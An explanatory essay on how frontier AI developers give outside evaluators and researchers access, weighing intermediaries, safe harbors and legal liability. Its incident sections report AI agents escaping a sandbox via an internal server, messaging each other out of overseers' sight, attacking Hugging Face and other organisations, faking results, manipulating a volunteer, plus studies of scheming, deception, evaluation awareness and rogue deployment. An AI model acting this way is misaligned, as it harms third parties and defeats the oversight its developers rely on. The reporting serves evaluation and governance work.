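# Why AI Developers Use or Avoid Intermediaries for Outside Researcher Access

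## What researcher access is and what an intermediary does

Researcher access is the permission and technical means that an AI company gives people outside it to study its models. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, break each decision about access into three parts: which group gets access, which part of the model they get access to, and the style of access, such as whether they can only view that part or also alter it.

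The decision matters most at frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the limit of current capability. They mostly keep these models closed, meaning that the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, stay on the developer's servers. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model, examine its internals and retrain it without asking permission. With a closed model, outsiders can only send text and get text back, through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send the requests automatically. The developer decides who may open an account, which version they can use, how many requests they can send and what else, if anything, they receive with the text, and it can close the account. Outsiders can use an unreleased model only if the developer invites them.

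Researchers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download, but some questions arise only in the strongest systems. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied a model their company had built, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. The search began with the publications of five AI organisations, so the sample leans toward industry and its totals are a poor guide to the field, but this bias less easily explains the gap between the two groups. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access often determined which projects they took up, and one recalled "entire projects" that an academic lab had passed over for lack of it.

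A commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 forum post, points out that people who want AI to speed up their own work can do without much of the access that researchers studying a model need, such as fine-tuning and a view of the model's internals. Those are also the kinds of access a developer has most reason to guard.

### What each level of access makes possible

Researchers can already do a good deal through the ordinary interface. For example, anyone with an account can send a model a few thousand medical questions, say in some of them that the user is a doctor, and count how often the advice differs. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought this access was enough for many evaluations, though it can be expensive for a university.

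Researchers can't use the released product to find out whether a model could walk a novice through making a pathogen, because the product refuses and the refusal doesn't show what the model knows. They need a model with its safeguards removed, often a "helpful-only" version that answers any request. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a study in which biology experts tried their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and scored how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

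Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on data the researcher chooses. It lets researchers test whether a model's good behavior survives such training. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees had a project on how models respond to fine-tuning, and said that without a practical way to do it there was basically no project.

Activations are the intermediate values a model computes while turning a prompt into an answer. Researchers can use them to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested, even when it doesn't say so. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of its own Mythos Preview model, which found that the model expressed awareness of testing at a rate of 0.8% and had unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%. An outsider reading only the model's text would have seen the smaller number. Apollo evaluates models professionally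 and would receive the access it argues for, though the figures come from Anthropic.

Training checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training. They let researchers look for behavior that is no longer visible when the model is released. Apollo Research worries in particular about scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides this from its developer. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), published by Apollo, argues that signs of scheming may be detectable halfway through training but not at the end. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this and that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in the wild.

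Researchers cannot answer some questions by studying any version of the model, such as whether the company's own monitoring would catch an AI agent that misbehaves. In 2026 an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and an employee of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. This kind of work depends on internal documents and conversations with staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, which examined an Anthropic risk report, drew on five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

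Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort most of this into three access levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They did so because the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but leaves the word vague.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time |
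|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers only, but including checkpoints, helpful-only versions and the model's written reasoning | Minimal, e.g. the developer's standing instructions to the model and a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning and the probabilities behind each word of output | Adds a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
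| AL3 | Adds full access to activations and custom training methods | Adds full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the Code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to something more innovative. This is their own reading of the Code, which they describe as open to interpretation. In practice, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, less time than even the lowest level calls for.

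Types of access can't be ranked on a single scale from least to most dangerous. Someone who reads internal documents may never use the model. Access to checkpoints falls under AL1 because the evaluator only queries them, yet Apollo warns that the raw reasoning of many checkpoints, in bulk, could help a rival copy the model. Some studies need nearly every kind of access at once. In July 2026, METR proposed that outsiders investigating an incident in which an AI agent misbehaved should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, The Decoder reported.

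### Who does the work

Someone has to do six jobs before and during any study that goes beyond the ordinary interface. Vetting means checking who a researcher is, what they plan to do and whether the developer can trust them with access. Setting scope means choosing the model version, the depth of access and the dates. Hosting means supplying the machines, accounts or locked rooms in which the study runs. Someone must also monitor use, in case a researcher studying dangerous chemistry starts using the model to carry it out, review the draft before publication, and settle disputes. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, has headings for most of these, including scoping, a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution and publication periods.

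A developer that chooses the researchers and sets their terms itself runs an in-house access program. A developer can instead give access to an intermediary, an organisation that acts as either an outside evaluator or an access broker. An outside evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research, uses the access to do its own study and reports the result. An access broker selects other researchers and passes the access on to them.

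| Task | In-house access program | Outside evaluator | Access broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Developer checks every applicant | Developer checks the evaluator, which answers for its staff | Broker checks every applicant |
| Setting scope | Developer | Developer and evaluator negotiate | Developer sets outer limits, broker approves projects within them |
| Hosting | Developer | Developer, sometimes on site | Developer, or a secure facility at the broker |
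| Monitoring use | Developer | Developer | Broker, alongside the developer's automatic checks |
| Reviewing publications | Developer | Evaluator, then developer | Broker, against an agreed list of secrets |
| Settling disputes | Developer | The two parties, under their contract | Broker, or a panel it appoints |

Contracts can move any of these tasks, and the last column describes a broker with real authority. A weaker one might only forward applications.

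A postdoctoral researcher might suspect that fine-tuning on harmless customer-service data makes a model less likely to refuse to help with nerve agents. To test this, she would want to fine-tune a developer's newest model on ten harmless datasets and question it after each one.

Under an in-house program, a researcher applies using the developer's form. An employee looks up her university and earlier papers, reads her plan, and might offer her last year's model and three datasets. She trains and queries the model on the developer's servers, so the developer can see her results as soon as she does. If her agreement gives the developer a say over her draft and she objects to a cut, she appeals to the developer.

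If the developer deals only with outside evaluators, a researcher who doesn't work for one gets no access. She can write to METR or Apollo and hope that her question interests them. If one of them takes it up, its staff negotiate the scope, run the fine-tuning and write the report, which she reads when everyone else does. The developer's control over that report depends on the contract. A redaction right lets the developer have information removed before publication. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 went further, requiring OpenAI's written approval before a tester published anything and treating the output of unreleased models as confidential. The evaluator can protest, but doing so could jeopardize its future access.

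When a developer uses an access broker, a researcher applies to the broker instead of the developer. The developer has already agreed to, for example, forty academic fine-tuning projects a year, and has listed what it considers trade secrets. The broker's reviewers check the researcher's background and judge her plan, so the developer doesn't choose her or her question. Her training runs most likely still take place on the developer's servers. Questions about nerve agents, for example, may still trigger an alert there, in which case the broker vouches for her. The broker then compares her draft with the list of trade secrets, and if the developer disputes a paragraph, the broker's panel decides.

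That last point is why a developer may welcome an outside evaluator and refuse a broker. The developer knows which organisation it is dealing with, which staff will take part and roughly what they will study. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff are to spend four months inside OpenAI on four agreed areas. This is an embedded assessment, a study by an outside evaluator whose staff work within the developer with access to its internal systems. The developer can also use an evaluator's work, whereas a broker's researchers may be studying something of no use to it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, lists extra capacity for a company's internal assessments among the things that outside assessors provide. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives another reason to use evaluators. The company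 wants to be accountable for its safety decisions but cannot publish all the evidence, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them publish conclusions.

The number of people with access also matters. Apollo points out that some secrets, such as a detail of the model's architecture, fit into a sentence or two, and that network controls can't stop a person from remembering them. Six people under confidentiality agreements are less of a worry than a new group of academics every year.

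A developer can also have the opposite preference. It might gladly let a broker hand out fine-tuning access to last year's model, because this saves it from reading applications, but refuse an evaluator whose purpose is to judge whether the company's safety claims are accurate.

### Two kinds of safe harbor

A researcher safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits or account bans. If the postdoc skipped the application and probed the public product for weaknesses, against its terms of use, a safe harbor would protect her from both. It would not give her fine-tuning access or anything else that the public lacks. A group of researchers asked developers for such a promise in 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, argues that safe harbors for third-party evaluators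 would make the industry more transparent.

A developer safe harbor is a rule that reduces a developer's liability if it meets set conditions, which might include outside review. If someone harmed by the model sues, the developer can defend itself partly by pointing to that review. A company could lobby hard for this protection and ignore safe harbors for researchers, which ask it to give up the threat of suing them.

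### The developer's decision

A developer weighing an intermediary against a program of its own can set out the choice as a sum. It gains by using the intermediary if

*legal protection + credibility + saved costs + regulatory credit > leaks + lost control over findings + lost in-house benefits*

Each term is an expected value, the size of the gain or loss multiplied by its probability. Legal protection is any reduction in what the developer might have to pay or in the claims it might have to defend in court, including through a developer safe harbor. Credibility is how much more customers, governments and the public believe a safety claim once an outsider has checked it. Saved costs are mainly the staff hours that vetting and supervision would otherwise take. Regulatory credit is lighter treatment by a regulator in return for cooperation, such as a smaller fine or a presumption that the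 company has complied with a rule.

The drawbacks include leaks of trade secrets and of information that would help someone misuse a model. The developer can lose control over findings, so a damaging result may come out at a time and in words it did not choose. It can also lose the benefits of dealing with researchers directly, such as seeing their results early.

The costs and benefits of using an intermediary depend on what access a developer already provides. A company that grants outsiders no access has no vetting costs to save and no in-house benefits to lose, unlike a company that already runs a program. The costs and benefits also depend on rivals. If several developers could share one intermediary, or if one company's openness made the whole industry look more trustworthy, a competitor could benefit without paying a share of the cost. A developer that would gain from using an intermediary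 may therefore do better by letting someone else pay first.

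## What frontier developers have chosen since 2023

When frontier developers have given outsiders access since 2023, they have mostly chosen evaluators, and usually the same few. No access broker chose the researchers in any of the deeper arrangements below. The evaluators' access has grown over time. In 2023 they sent prompts to a model shortly before its release, and by late 2026 some had desks in the developers' offices.

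### Tests before release

In early 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic let ARC Evals, a small team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, test GPT-4 and Claude before releasing them. The team, which became METR at the end of that year, wanted to know whether the models could get money and computing power, copy themselves and avoid shutdown. It could prompt GPT-4 but not fine-tune it, and OpenAI released a later version than the one the team had tested. METR later corrected some people's impression that these tests were a kind of audit, saying that it had no official oversight role at the companies, had worked under nondisclosure agreements, and had lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs.

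By late 2024 such tests were routine at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 rounds of model assessments from August 2024 to July 2026: 12 for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Apollo typically looked for deception, sabotage and scheming, often in a near-final checkpoint.

OpenAI and Anthropic both went back to Apollo after embarrassing results, which suggests they weren't choosing it to get favorable ones. In December 2024, Apollo found that OpenAI's o1 could scheme in a basic way and did so in tests, and OpenAI returned for nine more rounds. In May 2025, Apollo found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and Anthropic also returned. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

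OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) also describes joint research with Apollo that included stress tests of an early method for reducing scheming. Apollo was therefore helping to reduce the same behavior it looked for in OpenAI's models before release.

Access to the model itself also improved. According to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, OpenAI gave METR background information and the model's full reasoning traces for its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, which made METR more confident than usual in its risk assessment.

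OpenAI has said that it offers to pay its outside assessors and that some decline on principle. METR takes no fee for its assessments, though it accepts free API credits. It relies on other funding, and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed and no third party involved. Both published their results in August. Anthropic built scenarios that might lead a model to blackmail someone or leak documents, and had an AI agent run 50 investigations of each model, lasting about 100 turns apiece. It warned that its test setups mostly departed from OpenAI's recommended practice and might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models. The companies used each other's models only through an interface, so neither had to show its training data or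 internal documents to a rival.

### From the model to the company

Later in 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review a report rather than test a model. In the report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its models was low, and METR was to check that argument. For this first review, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and let it interview key employees. More reviews followed in 2026, including the one that drew on passages missing from the public report.

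METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is based on a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In May 2026, METR published a study of models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, all of which cooperated closely. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes it as the first systematic study of what new models could get away with inside the companies that built them. METR placed one of its staff, David Rein, inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses that a model could exploit. METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a copy that pursues its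 own goals, such as getting more computing power.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, where an AI agent must break into software and retrieve a string of text called a flag. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

Some of the tasks appeared to be impossible. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents found they could leave messages on an internal server meant for installing software, then used it to reach the internet. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts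 AI models and datasets, apparently to find clues about how the test would be scored.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the board.

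OpenAI then brought in two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms in unusual detail. The three were to spend two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July. After they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in total, and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits.

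OpenAI also decided what the outside investigators would examine. Fortune (2026) reported that the company asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. METR gives June 26 as the formal starting date, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents had done but not why OpenAI took so long to notice. OpenAI did admit that it had missed the May warning, but in its own account, which the investigators did not see before publication.

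METR acknowledged that it wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and editing. It stood by its conclusions.

The incident gave evaluators a strong argument for deeper access. By then, METR had documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants such access for itself, but it is right about the timing. The model behind most of the attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, so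 a pre-release test would never have covered it.

### The September pledges and Anthropic's evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's Sam Altman responded on September 12 by pledging "employee-like access". Companies that signed a White House accord made a looser promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

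Anthropic announced its first arrangement on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people from METR received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had most of the key evidence removed from the published version, but METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk.

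Anthropic also named SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Both get less access than METR. Anthropic was in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

Accenture is an odd fit with Anthropic's own criteria that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. In December 2025 Anthropic had announced a multi-year partnership in which the two companies were forming a joint business group and about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. An unfavorable evaluation could make it harder for Accenture to sell the services it builds on Claude. Accenture is large enough that those services may be a small part of its income, and it has far more staff than any of the nonprofits. But unlike METR, it would lose a customer if it stopped working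 with Anthropic.

### OpenAI's pilots against Altman's pledge

On November 16 OpenAI announced embedded assessments with four organisations. They include Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model).

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Length and payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training records, monitoring systems and some staff | Six people for four months; OpenAI supplies tools and compute |
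| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date; a further test of its monitoring is planned | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Two assessments; METR's policy is to take no fee |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning; selected tests and transcripts | Six weeks from early December; no fee, and OpenAI covers compute |
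| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform | Ongoing, with some findings published along the way |

The reinforcement learning in METR's row is training in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's agents had started sending each other messages during this kind of training.

The four have different jobs. METR sets its own priorities within the one training run. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use what it finds to make models safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also repeats a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

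These arrangements don't give outside researchers the access an employee has. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access "is not comparable" to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Apollo said its pilot fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

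NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the list.

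The reply is partly reasonable. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, which fits the idea of a first step. But the absence of an industry standard doesn't explain why four assessors got less access than Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, didn't mention the September pledge. Mowshowitz still welcomed the pilots, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything.

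The dispute became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said that discussions were continuing. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements and quotes a memo in which Nightingale judged the access too limited to assess the claims that Apollo was supposed to test.

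Both men could be right if Chen's word "initial" meant that OpenAI would start with a small piece and add to it. But the November announcement had offered selected models and checkpoints for the first stage alone. It had also said that Apollo would look at whether models misbehave during internal use, which can't be determined from one part of one model's training.

### The other developers

Google DeepMind has a thinner record. It took part in METR's four-company study, and Google said when it released Gemini 3 in November 2025 that it had obtained independent assessments from Apollo and two security firms, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Meta also took part in the METR study, and Apollo assessed its Muse Spark model in May 2026. Apollo found that the model often recognised it was being tested, and its rate of this "evaluation awareness" was the highest Apollo had observed up to then.

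Microsoft, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot appear in neither METR's four-company study nor Apollo's list. Their absence is weak evidence about what they do, because there are other evaluators, a company can commission private tests, and several of these companies test models with government institutes or through their own staff. But it does mean that the public record of deep access mostly covers Anthropic and OpenAI, so any general statement about "developers" relies heavily on those two companies.

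The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have another reason not to use intermediaries. They have released the weights of many of their best models, so researchers can study these without applying to anyone. METR published evaluations of DeepSeek and Alibaba models in 2025. A developer that releases weights no longer controls who does research on the model, so it has little left to delegate.

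Outside researchers still need the developer's help to get most training checkpoints and evidence about the company's own monitoring. They also need it to study a model before release, when the company may already have used it internally for months. The Hugging Face investigators depended on transcripts from OpenAI's systems, which a copy of the model's weights would not have contained. An intermediary for open-weight developers would have to work more on getting information and cooperation from the company than on providing access to the model.

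### Which patterns hold up

Developers' clearest preference is for evaluators over brokers. METR, Apollo, SecureBio, Accenture, Transluce and Goodfire all do the studies themselves. The nearest thing to a broker is the US National Science Foundation's pilot of a shared national AI research resource, which began in 2024 and takes applications from researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic contributed model access, but only through the ordinary interface, which carries little of the risk that makes developers careful. This suggests that developers will let someone else choose the researchers when the access is shallow.

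Deals are also mostly bilateral. OpenAI signed up four assessors at once and gave each a different scope. METR's four-company study was closer to a pooled exercise, but a single evaluator organised it, and the companies did not set up a common body to admit researchers. Some developers have pooled money, though. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with several philanthropic donors, announced a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research. Evaluators coordinate a little more. Transluce will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so that readers can compare assessments.

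Incidents and political pressure only partly explain why access has deepened. METR had been interviewing Anthropic's employees in 2025 and had someone inside the company before the July attack, so the trend was already under way, and more capable models would have been a reason to continue it. After the attack, investigators were on site within weeks, pledges followed in September, and evaluators were in the offices by October. The attack probably changed the pace, and OpenAI's position in particular. Rivalry also played a part, since Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's. The Apollo dispute suggests that a promise made under pressure can become narrower once lawyers and security staff turn it into terms.

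Academics mostly get interface credits, judging by developers' announcements, though nobody has published a count of who has which level of access. In those announcements, deep access goes to very small groups from specialist organisations, with six people from METR at Anthropic and six from Apollo at OpenAI. Academics sometimes get more access by collaborating with a company's own researchers, but the company chooses those academics. None of the 2026 arrangements would let a postdoc apply to fine-tune the newest model on ten datasets.

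### What the choices say about motives

Some of these choices are consistent with developers wanting credit for outside scrutiny without giving up control. OpenAI left its own handling of the Hugging Face incident out of the investigation, and protecting trade secrets does not seem to explain that. But the investigators had two days during a live incident, and may have had time to answer only a narrow question.

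Security concerns could also explain many of these choices. A developer that worries about theft has reason to admit few people, regardless of how it views criticism. That worry has some basis, since attackers stole an API key from METR in 2026 and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers may also keep assessors out of Slack simply because employees discuss the company's other work there.

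Another explanation is a shortage of evaluators. Few organisations can judge a frontier training run, and some Anthropic staff have doubted that anyone outside could yet carry out a full audit. People at METR, however, have thought that the companies' willingness to share access was a tighter limit than METR's own capacity. METR's $71 million in new funding somewhat weakens the case for scarcity, though building an experienced staff takes time.

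Comparing METR's access at two companies is a rough way to separate these explanations. In the autumn of 2026 it had employee-like access at Anthropic and, a month later, an agreement covering a single training run at OpenAI. METR's skill and trustworthiness were the same in both places, so a shortage of good evaluators can't explain the difference. Security alone can't explain it either, unless OpenAI's secrets are more exposed than Anthropic's, which is possible after the July break-in. Other possible explanations include METR's longer history of reviewing Anthropic's reports and a difference in how much each company wants outsiders to see. It isn't clear from the record which matters more.

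The absence of brokers is even harder to interpret. A company's choice shows what it prefers among the options it had, and there is no sign that a broker with a secure facility, trained reviewers and an agreed list of trade secrets has ever approached a frontier developer. The companies may have gone without brokers because they never received such an offer, rather than because they rejected one.

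Developers publicise the access they grant but say little about the access they deny, so refusals would be more informative than announcements. When its pilot ends, Transluce plans to publish what access it asked for, which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

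## How delegated vetting changes a developer's legal exposure

A detailed proposal for brokers predates most of these deals. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggested that developers let universities, nonprofits or public bodies approve researchers on their behalf, much as Meta had let the University of Michigan act as a go-between for research on its user data. Each partner would get its own API keys, choose who could use them, and be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys.

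Longpre and colleagues mainly wanted to protect researchers from developers. They asked companies to promise a legal safe harbor from lawsuits and a technical safe harbor from account bans to good-faith researchers who follow set rules for reporting flaws. Neither promise would help a developer if the research harmed a third party who then sued. The proposal also leaves open whether a partner "responsible" for misuse would merely lose its keys or have to pay the victim, which a developer's lawyers would want to settle first.

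### What developers promise researchers

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere, and found that none offered researchers comprehensive protection. Most companies' terms of service prohibited jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Promises not to sue mostly covered traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney let users appeal a suspension. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which those three companies and Anthropic had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

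The account of researchers' fears comes from informal discussions with the authors' colleagues who had gone ahead with this kind of work, so it can't show how many others the legal risk deterred.

OpenAI extended its promise to some academic safety research after reading a draft of the paper. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later began paying for new jailbreaks that work across many dangerous subjects. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people to report software flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees not to sue good-faith researchers, exempts them from some of its terms, and supports them if a third party brings a claim over authorised research. The announcement named no AI developer that had adopted it.

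OpenAI (2026) started a bounty program for safety flaws in March, but it excludes jailbreaks except in occasional private campaigns. OpenAI picks the participants in its biology bounty and has them sign a nondisclosure agreement. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) still lists lost access and legal threats among the risks to researchers, but it cites the 2024 paper for this, so it is weak evidence about the present. Developers have extended their promises mostly on their own terms and to people they choose themselves. They have not widely adopted the part of the proposal that would have let partners choose.

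### A researcher who misuses the model

Suppose a university researcher gets approval to study how well a new model finds software flaws, and receives a version without its cyber safeguards. Instead, he uses it to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital has to postpone treatment, and a patient is injured as a result.

The researcher is liable and has probably committed a crime, but he is unlikely to have enough money to compensate the patient. The patient's lawyers will therefore consider suing the university, the hospital if its security was poor, and above all the developer.

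Their most likely theory is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. Under strict liability, the alternative, the developer would have to pay even if it had been careful. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes law professor Ryan Calo's view that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. The patient would then have to show that the developer was careless, which is harder while there is no settled standard for reasonable safety practice.

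The developer would argue that the researcher's crime caused the injury. American courts often accept this defense, but generally not when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A company that hands out a powerful hacking tool after a poor background check can't easily argue that hacking was unforeseeable.

An intermediary would change some of these claims much more than others:

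| Claim against the developer | If the developer vetted him | If an intermediary vetted him |
|---|---|---|
| It admitted the wrong person | The patient attacks the developer's own checks | The patient must usually show that the developer chose the intermediary carelessly or ignored a warning |
| It removed the safeguards and set weak limits | The developer answers for its decision | No real change, because the developer still made the decision |
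| It failed to notice the misuse | The developer answers for its monitoring | Little change if the model ran on the developer's servers |
| The model was a defective product | The quality of the vetting matters little | Little change |

The first row reflects the general American rule on independent contractors. A company that hires one usually isn't liable for the contractor's negligence, but it must take reasonable care to pick a competent one if the work could injure people. A developer that uses a broker would have to defend its choice of one partner instead of hundreds of researchers, which is an advantage because it can document one choice thoroughly. It's less certain that a court would treat an independent broker, which the developer may not pay, like a hired contractor.

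Product liability is uncertain for other reasons. US courts haven't settled when an AI model counts as a product. The European Union's new product liability directive expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. But it deals with products supplied commercially, so a special version of a model lent to one research project might fall outside it. The patient would also struggle to argue that the missing safeguards were a defect, since the study required their removal.

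### What happened when outside tests went wrong

Outside evaluators had accidents in 2026 while testing models with safeguards removed, although AI agents rather than dishonest researchers caused them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, describes one of its own in its *Incident Report*. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, invented several identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code. He refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

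Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that a search of 141,006 of its own test runs found three in which Claude had reached the internet through the test environment of an outside evaluator, Irregular, and broken into the systems of three organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames a misconfiguration in that environment and says that Claude was deliberately run without cyber safeguards. Meta also blamed Irregular for a break-in by a Meta model, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Irregular said it had fixed the problems.

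The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned companies against treating the summer's incidents alike, because different controls had failed. Which control failed also matters when a developer delegates a test. A developer that reasonably relied on a specialist to seal off the test has a fair defense if the specialist makes a mistake, but a weaker one if it knew that a model without safeguards would have access to the open internet.

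Lawyers still focused on the developers. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that a company could face a claim of recklessness under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, if it disables safeguards while a model has some connection to outside networks. They mention Anthropic's "misconfiguration" but don't treat the evaluator's part in it as freeing the company from liability.

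The weak point in their theory is intent. The provision they rely on requires only recklessness about the damage, but the break-in itself must be intentional, and no court has decided whose intent counts when an AI agent breaks in. The statute also bars civil suits for the negligent design of software, so an ordinary negligence claim looks like the greater danger to a developer. Courts have hardly tested any of this, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he had no plans to sue, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

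### Duties that stay with the developer

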